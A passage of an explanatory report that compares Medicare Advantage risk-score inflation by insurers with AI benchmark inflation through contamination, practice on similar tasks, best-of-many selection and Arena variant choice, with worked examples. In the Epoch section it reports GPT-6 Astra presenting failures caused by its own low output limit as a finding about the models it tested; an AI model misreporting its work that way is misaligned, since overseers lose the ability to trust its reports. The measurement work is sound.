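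| Average score in private plans, if everyone records alike | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Average score in traditional Medicare | 1.050 | 1.071 |
| County average, if everyone records alike | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| County average, if private insurers add 0.064 per patient | 1.0128 | 1.0192 |

Both groups' averages rise, even though no patient's score has changed, because the people who moved were healthier than the group they left and sicker than the group they joined. The county average stays at exactly 1, because it changes only if the same person gets a different score under a private insurer. In the last row, it rises by 0.0064 when private enrolment rises by 10 percentage points. Dividing 0.0064 by 0.10 gives the 0.064 that insurers add per patient.

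Geruso and Layton applied this to 3,128 real counties from 2006 to 2011. A new drug benefit had made private plans more attractive, and their national share of patients doubled between 2005 and 2011, though growth varied widely by county. Geruso and Layton compared each county with itself over time, removed changes common to the whole country, and found that average scores rose more where private enrolment rose more. A 10-percentage-point rise in private enrolment went with a rise of 0.64 percentage points in the county's average score, so a patient's score was about 6.4% higher in a private plan than it would have been in traditional Medicare. A real change in health of that size would be equivalent to 39% of all the patients becoming diabetic.

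Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so someone who switches to a private insurer in January keeps the old score for a year. If the insurer's recording is responsible, the county average should start to rise only the year after people switch. Geruso and Layton found almost no change in the year of the switch and a clear rise the year after. By the second year, the estimate was 8.7%. That may mean insurers add more diagnoses the longer they have a patient, or it may partly reflect people who joined at 65, whose first diagnosis-based scores arrive later.

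They also checked whether people in the counties were really becoming sicker. Growth in private enrolment had no relation to death rates among older residents, or to the age and sex part of the score, which insurers cannot influence. It also had no relation to new cancer cases in the counties where an independent registry counts them.

### Closer ties between insurer and doctor

Section 2's model predicts more inflation where the scored party can prepare more easily. Medicare insurers need doctors to record the diagnoses, and some insurers have much more influence over their doctors than others. Scores were about 7% higher in plans with loose networks of preferred doctors and about 10% higher in health maintenance organisations, which manage care more tightly. They were about 16% higher in plans owned by medical providers, compared with 6% in all other private plans. Whether a plan was run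 for profit made no significant difference.

Geruso and Layton call this suggestive, because provider-owned plans may differ in other ways. AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, reports a study estimating that insurers received $33 billion in 2021 from recording differences, 42% of which went to UnitedHealth Group. Kaiser Permanente also complicates the finding, because its risk scores were below the industry average although its doctors work almost entirely for its own members. Close ties to doctors seem to enable an insurer to raise scores but don't guarantee that it will.

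### Limits of the county method

The largest worry is that the same doctors treat both kinds of patient, so a doctor trained by private insurers to record more may do it for everyone. Suppose the switch in the invented county also led doctors to add 0.01 to the score of each of the 700 patients left in traditional Medicare. The county average would rise by a further 0.007, and the method would put the difference at 13.4% instead of 6.4%. Hayford and Burns (2018) argue in *Medicare Advantage Enrollment and Beneficiary Risk Scores* that something like this happened, with market-wide changes raising scores for all Medicare patients as private enrolment grew.

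Geruso and Layton tested their result on individual insurance claims from Massachusetts, where the share of patients in private plans had barely changed for several years, so any such habits had probably already spread. They followed about 45,000 people through their 65th birthdays. Before 65, when all had ordinary commercial insurance, the scores of those who would later choose a private Medicare plan moved in parallel with the scores of those who would choose traditional Medicare. Afterwards, the private group's scores rose relative to the other group's, by 4.7% to 5.8% on average and by about 10% after three years. These figures leave out diagnoses that insurers added by chart review, so they are probably too low. But they cover only one state, only people who had just turned 65, and, on the traditional side, only those who had bought supplementary insurance.

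So the county estimate, which covers 2006 to 2011, is unlikely to be mostly a spillover. But insurers have had many years since then to get better at finding diagnoses. Neither method can show whether the extra diagnoses were true.

### MedPAC's estimate for 2024

MedPAC makes the best-known current estimate with a simpler calculation, described in a presentation (MedPAC, 2023). The calculation uses four national averages: the full risk score and the score predicted from demographics alone, each for private plans and for traditional Medicare.

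$$1 + \text{coding intensity} = \frac{\text{private full score} \,/\, \text{traditional full score}}{\text{private demographic score} \,/\, \text{traditional demographic score}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that private patients have a full score of 1.045 and a demographic score of 0.95, while both scores are 1 in traditional Medicare. Age and sex alone predict that the private patients will cost 5% less than those in traditional Medicare, but adding diagnoses changes the prediction to 4.5% more. Dividing 1.045 by 0.95 gives 1.10, a coding intensity of 10%.

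MedPAC estimated in March 2026 that private plans' risk scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. It projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. After the 5.9% cut to plans' scores, they would still be about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. Insurers differ widely. Eight had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024, while 16% of private-plan members were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the cut.

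MedPAC attributes the whole difference to recording. As MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference poster, the calculation makes no allowance for private patients being sicker than others with the same demographic profile. If they are, the estimate is too high. The available evidence doesn't suggest that they are. A study summarised by AJMC used physical examinations and laboratory tests from a 2015–2018 national survey, conducted without insurers' involvement, and found similar rates of five chronic conditions, including diabetes and kidney disease, in the two groups. In Massachusetts, people who later chose private plans had lower risk scores before 65 than those who didn't. If private patients are healthier for their age, MedPAC's estimate is too low.

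MedPAC's projections have been less reliable than its measurements. In its 2025 report it put coding intensity for that year at 16.4%, and a year later it lowered the figure by about a quarter, to 12.5%, without correcting its basic method. Correa and Patil explain in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that the earlier projection used data from 2023, when CMS still used an older set of weights. The revision used data from 2024, when CMS began phasing in new weights, and risk scores had also grown more slowly than MedPAC expected.

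### A much lower estimate from CMS staff

In January 2026, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp of CMS estimated in *An Updated Analysis of Coding Pattern Differences in Medicare Advantage* (Health Affairs Scholar) that only 1.5 to 2 percentage points of coding intensity remained uncorrected. Most of the gap between this estimate and MedPAC's 14% exists because the two figures measure different things.

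MedPAC's 14% is the difference before the 5.9% cut, and the CMS figure is the difference that remains after it. The two figures also use different years and weights. According to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026), the CMS paper took the diagnoses that insurers reported for 2022 and rescored them with the new weights, which CMS had not yet introduced that year. According to Arnold Ventures, the CMS paper reached the same 17% as MedPAC when it used the weights in force in 2022.

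| Estimate | Weights | Before the 5.9% cut | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, MedPAC and CMS staff | Old | 17% | 10% |
| 2022 rescored, CMS staff | New | About 8% | 1.5–2% |
| 2024, MedPAC | Mixture of old and new | 14% | About 7% |
| 2026 projection, MedPAC | New | 10% | 4% |

(The 8% and the 7% are calculated from the other figures.) Under the new weights, then, the real disagreement is between about 8% and about 10%. KFF attributes this gap to growth in coding intensity between 2022 and 2026, which the CMS exercise leaves out by design. The exercise rescored diagnoses that insurers reported in 2022, when they were looking for ones that paid well under the old weights. It therefore shows what the new weights would have done if nobody had reacted to them, and Adler and colleagues conclude that it probably overstates the real effect. MedPAC's figure for 2026 is also a projection, and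 its previous projection was too high, so it will take the 2026 data to show which estimate is closer.

Insurers' groups reject MedPAC's method altogether. Better Medicare Alliance (2026) cites a report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 although the program hadn't changed, and objects that the calculation leaves out most patients. MedPAC's estimates do depend on its method. When it revised an older approach, which tracked how fast scores grew in each group, its estimate for 2021 rose from 10.8% to 13.2%. But CMS staff reproduced the 17%, and Geruso and Layton found a sizeable difference with a method that doesn't rely on MedPAC's assumption about health. There is very little doubt that scores were inflated, though the amount is uncertain by several percentage points.

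CMS's decision to keep the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9% is weak evidence against MedPAC, though AHIP (2025), the insurers' lobby, argued that it was in effect a rebuttal. CMS has never cut more than the minimum, even for 2022, when its own staff put the difference at 17%.

### True diagnoses that still inflate payments

Some of the extra diagnoses are false. Parduhn (2026) reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that federal auditors found two plans, one run by Humana and one by UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated how ill their members were, at a cost of almost $180 million over two years. Other extra diagnoses are for conditions that patients really have but that traditional Medicare's doctors never recorded. Insurers often defend high scores on this ground, but accurate records can also lead to overpayment, because CMS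 sets the weights using traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

In a simplified example, traditional Medicare covers 100 patients. Eighty cost $10,000 a year each, and the other 20 have a condition that raises their cost to $12,000, so the total is $1,040,000. Doctors record the condition in only 10 of the 20. The 90 patients without the diagnosis therefore include 10 unrecorded cases, which raises that group's average cost to $10,222. Patients with the diagnosis cost $12,000. CMS would set the extra payment for the diagnosis at the difference, $1,778. This formula pays out exactly $1,040,000 when applied to traditional Medicare's own records.

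Now a private insurer enrols 100 identical patients and correctly records all 20 cases. It receives $10,222 for each patient plus $1,778 for each of the 20 cases, or about $1,057,800 in total. Although every diagnosis is true, the insurer is overpaid by 1.7% because the basic payment already included the cost of the 10 extra cases.

This is score inflation as defined in section 1, because a risk score should measure expected cost, and expected cost has not changed. Many doctors would instead define upcoding as recording more than a complete and honest examination would find. Geruso and Layton object that complete recording is hard even to define. For example, a patient's blood sugar may cross the threshold for diabetes several times in a year, and medical bodies revise the threshold. They also point out that recording costs money. A thorough record may help a doctor treat the patient, but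 an insurer that earns money from each diagnosis will keep searching well after the cost of the search exceeds the benefit to the patient.

### Patients who cost less than their scores predict

Private plans also tend to attract patients who cost less than their scores predict, which MedPAC calls favourable selection. If a patient who dislikes doctors is predicted to cost $12,000 but would cost only $9,000, Medicare overpays by $3,000 even though every diagnosis is correct. MedPAC estimates that favourable selection raises payments by about 11% in 2026, or $57 billion, more than twice the $22 billion it attributes to coding.

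MedPAC estimates favorable selection by comparing the costs of people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan, before they moved, with those of similar people who stayed. A year of unusually low costs is often followed by a more normal one, so MedPAC lets the difference shrink over time at the rate it observes among people who stayed. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* explains that MedPAC then has to use figures from outside research to extrapolate to private-plan members who did not switch during the study. The newer study uses private insurers' own records of care for that step.

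In total, MedPAC expects Medicare to spend 14% more on private-plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. This is separate from MedPAC's figure for coding intensity in 2024, which is also 14%. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, estimates a lower total, of between 5% and 10%, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026).

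### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Like private insurers, AI developers supply much of the evidence for their own scores, and that evidence can mislead even if every published result is true. If a benchmark's passing mark was set using models with short time limits, a developer that allows far more time can pass honestly and still give a wrong impression of how its model compares. An evaluator that checks only for false answers would miss this problem, which also arises when weights calculated from thin diagnosis records are applied to thorough ones.

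An AI developer also has more control over its model than any insurer has over its doctors. Geruso and Layton's evidence about provider-owned plans therefore suggests that inflation would be greater in AI. The 16% figure itself doesn't carry over, because insurers earn a fixed sum per point, while a developer's reward may depend on overtaking a competitor. A benchmark may also be obsolete within a year or two, so developers may have much less time to study it than insurers have had to study Medicare's weights.

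The county method doesn't transfer to AI evaluation. It works because the health of a whole county changes slowly, so a sudden rise in recorded illness must come from changes in how illness is recorded. AI models' abilities can improve a great deal between one release and the next, so a sudden rise in scores may reflect real improvement. Evaluators also have no equivalent of traditional Medicare, a large group of similar systems whose developers gain nothing from the score. The closest substitute is a second, independent test of the same model.

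Medicare can also compare the costs its scores predicted with what patients in traditional Medicare actually went on to cost. Few AI benchmarks have an agreed outcome to check scores against. Training a model for a benchmark also changes the model, sometimes for the better, whereas adding a diagnosis from an old chart doesn't change how ill the patient is.

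## Tuning AI models to public benchmarks

There are three main reasons a model can score higher on a public benchmark than its general ability would suggest. Its training data may include copies of the questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The developer may have trained it on other questions of the same type or in the same format. Or the developer may have tried many versions of the model on the benchmark and kept the one that scored best. Each of these leaves different evidence, so a check that detects one can miss the others.

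### Contamination

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for passages that match test questions. A common method is to look for runs of 13 consecutive words that appear in both. *CoEval* (2026), which describes a system for generating new test questions, used this method to compare 400 generated questions with 491 from five well-known benchmarks. But matching exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

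Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they have to test indirectly whether it was trained on the benchmark questions. They can hide part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to supply it. If the missing words don't follow from the rest of the question, a model that gets them right has probably seen the original. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this kind of test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three supplied the missing text correctly much less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmark questions. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a single correct guess is weak evidence that a model has seen the question.

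Another approach is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A search for matching text first flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions as contaminated, and contamination was estimated to raise accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. (The highest rate, two thirds in philosophy, is probably based on about nine questions.) The researchers then rewrote 100 questions to refer to their subject matter indirectly. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored an average of 7.0 points lower on the rewritten versions, and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. Indirect questions can also be harder to understand, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with memory.

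Evidence that a model has memorized a question doesn't by itself show that its score is inflated, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. Conversely, training on a question may help a model answer it even if the model can't reproduce the question.

Developers can also inherit contamination. Many academic teams and smaller companies start from a public base model, which another developer has trained on a large body of text but not yet turned into an assistant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A team that builds on such a model can publish an inflated score even if it kept test questions out of its own data.

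### Training on the test task

A developer can remove every copied test question from its training data and still train on thousands of similar ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can find training tasks that repeat a test item, but it is not designed to find different command-line tasks in the same style, and practice on those could raise a Terminal-Bench score considerably.

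Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it malpractice, but they worry that some developers do much more of it than others, so a comparison of two models may partly measure which developer prepared more.

To detect whether models had already practiced on tasks similar to a benchmark's, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided several dozen base models into those trained before and after November 2023. For a given amount of training computation, the newer models scored higher on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same task-specific examples and tested them again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from earlier practice on similar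 tasks.

The researchers also tested the effect of question format. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored them by how probable they found each possible answer. The newer models did have an advantage when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple-choice items in the style of MMLU. Both formats required the same knowledge, so the newer models were probably better at choosing a lettered option.

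It is less clear how much of this is score inflation. Learning to pick the right letter has little use outside an exam, but a model that has practised thousands of school mathematics problems may really be better at school mathematics. In the terms of section 2, this kind of preparation has some value $h$. Equal fine-tuning can make the comparison between models fairer, but it can't measure $h$.

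### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers make many versions of a model and can test each one on a public benchmark as often as they like. As section 2 noted, the highest-scoring of several equally good versions will score too high by luck alone. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on a benchmark of 500 questions varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The best of ten such versions will therefore score about 2.8 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 4.5. With 5,000 questions, the best of 100 gains only about 1.4 points.

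These figures assume that luck affects each version's score independently. In practice, versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the gain from picking the best is usually smaller. Developers who try private variants on a leaderboard gain in a similar way. A developer can also select for high scores gradually, by keeping each change to the training method that raises the score and dropping the rest.

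Searching the training data would not reveal that a version was chosen for its benchmark score, because the model may never have seen a test question. An evaluator can detect this by testing the chosen and rejected versions on new questions. If the chosen version was merely lucky, its lead should shrink or disappear.

### Comparing public questions with new ones

Testing a model on new questions, the method introduced in section 1, can reveal lucky selection as well as memorised answers. The evaluator has to keep the new questions from developers and test the model on the public and new questions under the same conditions. But a lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder, so the evaluator also tests a reference group, ideally models or people who can't have seen the public questions.

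| | Public questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in question | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Reference group | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| Excess drop | | | 8 |

The reference group's 2-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. Subtracting it leaves 8 points as the estimated inflation. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

$$\text{excess drop} = (P_m - N_m) - (P_r - N_r)$$

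Here $P$ and $N$ are scores on public and new questions, $m$ is the model and $r$ is the reference group.

*CoEval* describes a small experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those questions and 100 new ones. They also tested the same model before this training, and GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model.

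| | Public questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after memorising | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| Small model before memorising | 62.5 | 53 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 81 | 3.5 |

The memorising model beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions but lost to it on the new ones. The excess drop is about 16 points relative to the untrained small model and would be more than 22 relative to GPT-4o mini, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference group.

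The training also raised the small model's score on the new questions by 21 points. Memorising 200 answers is unlikely to have taught it that much science. It may have learned how to answer questions of this type, which would be training on the test task. The new questions are of the same type, so all 21 points would count as real improvement under this design.

### When the new questions are harder

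Unequal difficulty is the most serious problem with this design. A reference group solves it only if harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, which they usually don't. Suppose the new questions cut every model's odds of a right answer by 40%. A model that scored 90 on the public questions will score 84.4, while one that scored 50 will score 37.5. The evaluator would find that the weaker model's score fell about 7 points more, although neither model had memorised anything.

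The problem is small when the model and the reference group start from similar scores. In the example with scores of 90 and 85, calculating in odds instead of percentage points changes the excess drop only from 8 to 8.6.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that came out nearly a decade ago. AI models have been trained on a lot of text about the game, so Epoch also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that at the hardest settings OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel.

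The model and the humans started too far apart for a comparison to show whether the model's old score depended on what it had read. With those players as a rough reference group, the model gained 18 points in the new game and the humans gained 10, which suggests that what it had read didn't help its old score. But the humans' odds of winning more than tripled while the model's rose by a factor of 2.6, which suggests the opposite. Prior knowledge is still unlikely to explain most of the model's skill, since the model could play the new game reasonably well.

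Chance also matters. With 200 questions in each set, the 10-point drop in the first table would have a margin of error of about 7 points. If the reference models have also seen the public questions, their scores are inflated, and the estimate for the model being examined will be too low.

New test questions don't stay unseen for long, either. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model through its online interface sends the full question to the company that runs it. Any question the company logs could end up in later training data.

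### What earlier comparisons found

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether progress in image recognition was an illusion created by years of competition on the same images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the classifiers largely kept their ranking, and those that had done best on the old images generally lost the least. This suggests that developers had not mainly been choosing whatever happened to suit the old images, because the most finely tuned classifiers should then have lost the most.

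Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably slightly harder. They had drawn three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidate images, using different rules about how many human labellers had to agree on what an image showed. On the version that best matched the original, average accuracy fell by about 12 points. On another it fell by about 3, and on the version with the most agreement it rose by about 2. A small choice in building the test could therefore make the whole drop appear or vanish. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found an error in how the closest version had been matched to the original's difficulty. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

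Language models were more concerning because their training data could include the test itself. Truong and colleagues cite an early example from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are too few to estimate score inflation reliably, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI paid people to write more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI, and called the new set GSM1k. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some families of models, such as Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on the new problems. The largest drop was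 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. Scores for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dropped very little.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's text, as a sign of whether it had seen the questions. Models more likely to generate the text tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. Some developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen their final versions by GSM8K score. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

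The small drops among leading models don't prove that their training data contained none of the test questions. A model that can solve 95% of school mathematics problems has at most 5 points to gain from remembering the answers. Memorisation can add far more on a difficult benchmark that the model would otherwise fail.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, affected leading models. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

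OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem statement never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the problem statement had left out.

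These faults increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that remembers the human fix can pass by using the same function name, which a model that has never seen the fix can only guess. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible.

In the questioning described in section 1, GPT-5 had the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5's questions could give away the answer, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the task and the exact line numbers of the fix.

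OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model could recall, or how the models would do on equivalent new problems. But the 31 nearly impossible problems allow a rough estimate of how much memory raised GPT-5.2's score. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added about 6 points. The figure would be lower if it guessed a few correctly, and higher if memory also helped it with ordinary problems.

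OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement partly because the same questioning showed that models remembered much less of it. Some models recalled details, but none could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks (see section 1). In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported both the leaked questions in base models and more signs that AI agents were recalling hidden tests.

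### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

If benchmark scores are inflated, models with similar scores might differ much more on real work. Epoch AI found such a difference in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

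Inflated benchmark scores might explain part of this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% on the work tasks in an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra's index score was then 169 (Mantell and Stewart), and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable 5.2, OpenAI's newer model had gained roughly 5 points on the index and nothing on the work tasks, which is the pattern that inflated scores would produce.

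But narrow benchmarks would also produce a gap between benchmark scores and real work. Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research. In October, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A model could make this mistake even if it had earned its benchmark score honestly. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores and real work diverge. Models are trained to the benchmarks, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and benchmark designers often aim to compare new AI systems with older ones instead of with people.

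A single index number can also hide large differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier set of index scores, in which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Even without gaming, two models can have equal totals because one is better at mathematics and the other at programming, and the second will be more useful to an employer who mostly needs programming.

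Another set of work tasks put the same two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Both models came out within weeks of the benchmark's launch on November 1, so their developers had little time to prepare for it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's ability were largely an illusion created by familiar benchmarks, it should have done badly here too. (The safety filters on both models blocked some tasks, which makes their overall scores less reliable.)

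The Epoch task set was also small. The October round had 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once. If one model completed two tasks that another failed entirely, that would be enough to put them 18 points apart.

In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says he is fairly sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, would also do well on similar questions they had not seen. Such a score can be free of inflation and still be weak evidence that a model can do a scientist's job. To tell inflation from narrowness, Epoch would need to give both models new questions of the same types as those in its index. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score dropped much further than Fable 5.2's, inflation would be the better explanation. If both models held their scores, the index was measuring real skills that Epoch's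 work tasks use less.

### How large the inflation is

Memorised questions and lucky selection probably add between 0 and about 6 points to the scores of leading developers' models on an established public benchmark. The low end comes from GSM1k and the high end from the nearly impossible problems on SWE-bench Verified, and the estimate of 3 to 5 points for contaminated material in MMLU falls between them. For other developers, 8 points or more is plausible. The highest figure from a comparison with new questions is 16 points (see section 1), which *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) reported for some models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

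This range is rough, and most of the accuracy comparisons behind it used models that are now old. The 2026 tests of newer models mostly measured what the models could recall, which is easier to show than how that recall affected their scores. The range also leaves out training on the test task, which may well matter more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed most of the newer models' advantage by giving every model the same training on the task, but nobody yet knows how much of such an advantage users would notice.

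Score inflation seems to be greatest among developers somewhat behind the leaders, whose models can gain more from memorized answers, and among teams that build on contaminated base models. Leading developers' scores are most likely to be inflated on hard benchmarks whose answers are on the public web, especially if passing requires a detail that the question leaves out.

Memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of the rise in benchmark scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum and were statistically hard to tell apart. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. Developers can't train models on questions they have never seen, so real improvement and practice on similar tasks must account for much of the progress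 on the private benchmarks.

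## Preference leaderboards: choosing the variant and the style

Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on users' votes, has no fixed questions for developers to memorise. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched it in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

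Developers can still raise their ratings without making a better model. They can test several versions and release the one that scores best, and they can find out what voters tend to like.

### How votes become ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

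$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the strength of model $i$. The operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then convert them to a more familiar scale:

$$\text{rating} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

Leaving ties aside, two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles. A model that leads by 10 points should win 51.4% of them, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64%. The formula can also compare models that haven't met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C.

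One number can't capture everything about a model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used Arena votes to test the assumption that it can, and found that the assumption fails for models that give similar answers. The prompts also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that English prompts fell from more than 80% of the total in April 2023 to about half by January 2025. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, so their ratings rested mainly on older prompts. A retired model that was good at Russian, for example, could be underrated.

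### Choosing the best of many variants

Each rating is uncertain because it is based on a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. As on fixed benchmarks, the highest rating among several equally good variants will usually be inflated by chance.

| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Points, after 1,000 votes each | Points, after 3,000 votes each |
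|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Going from 10 to 27 adds less than half a standard error.

In practice, a developer's variants differ in their true ratings. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across 27 variants, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest-rated variant will score about 42 points above the average one. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 reflect a real difference in how often the variant wins votes. Larger differences between variants therefore increase the gain from choosing the top one but reduce luck's share of that gain.

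Those 38 points may still be score inflation if the goal is to measure general ability. The chosen variant might reason better than the others, or it might just be wordier. A developer who picks the highest-scoring variant can therefore select for style without training for it.

Luck inflates the top score even when every developer enters only one model, because the top score is the highest of many uncertain results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this on benchmarks with fixed tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and checked how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They estimated that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this estimated error. Across 14 benchmarks,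 the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't reduce the error, which comes from having too few tasks.

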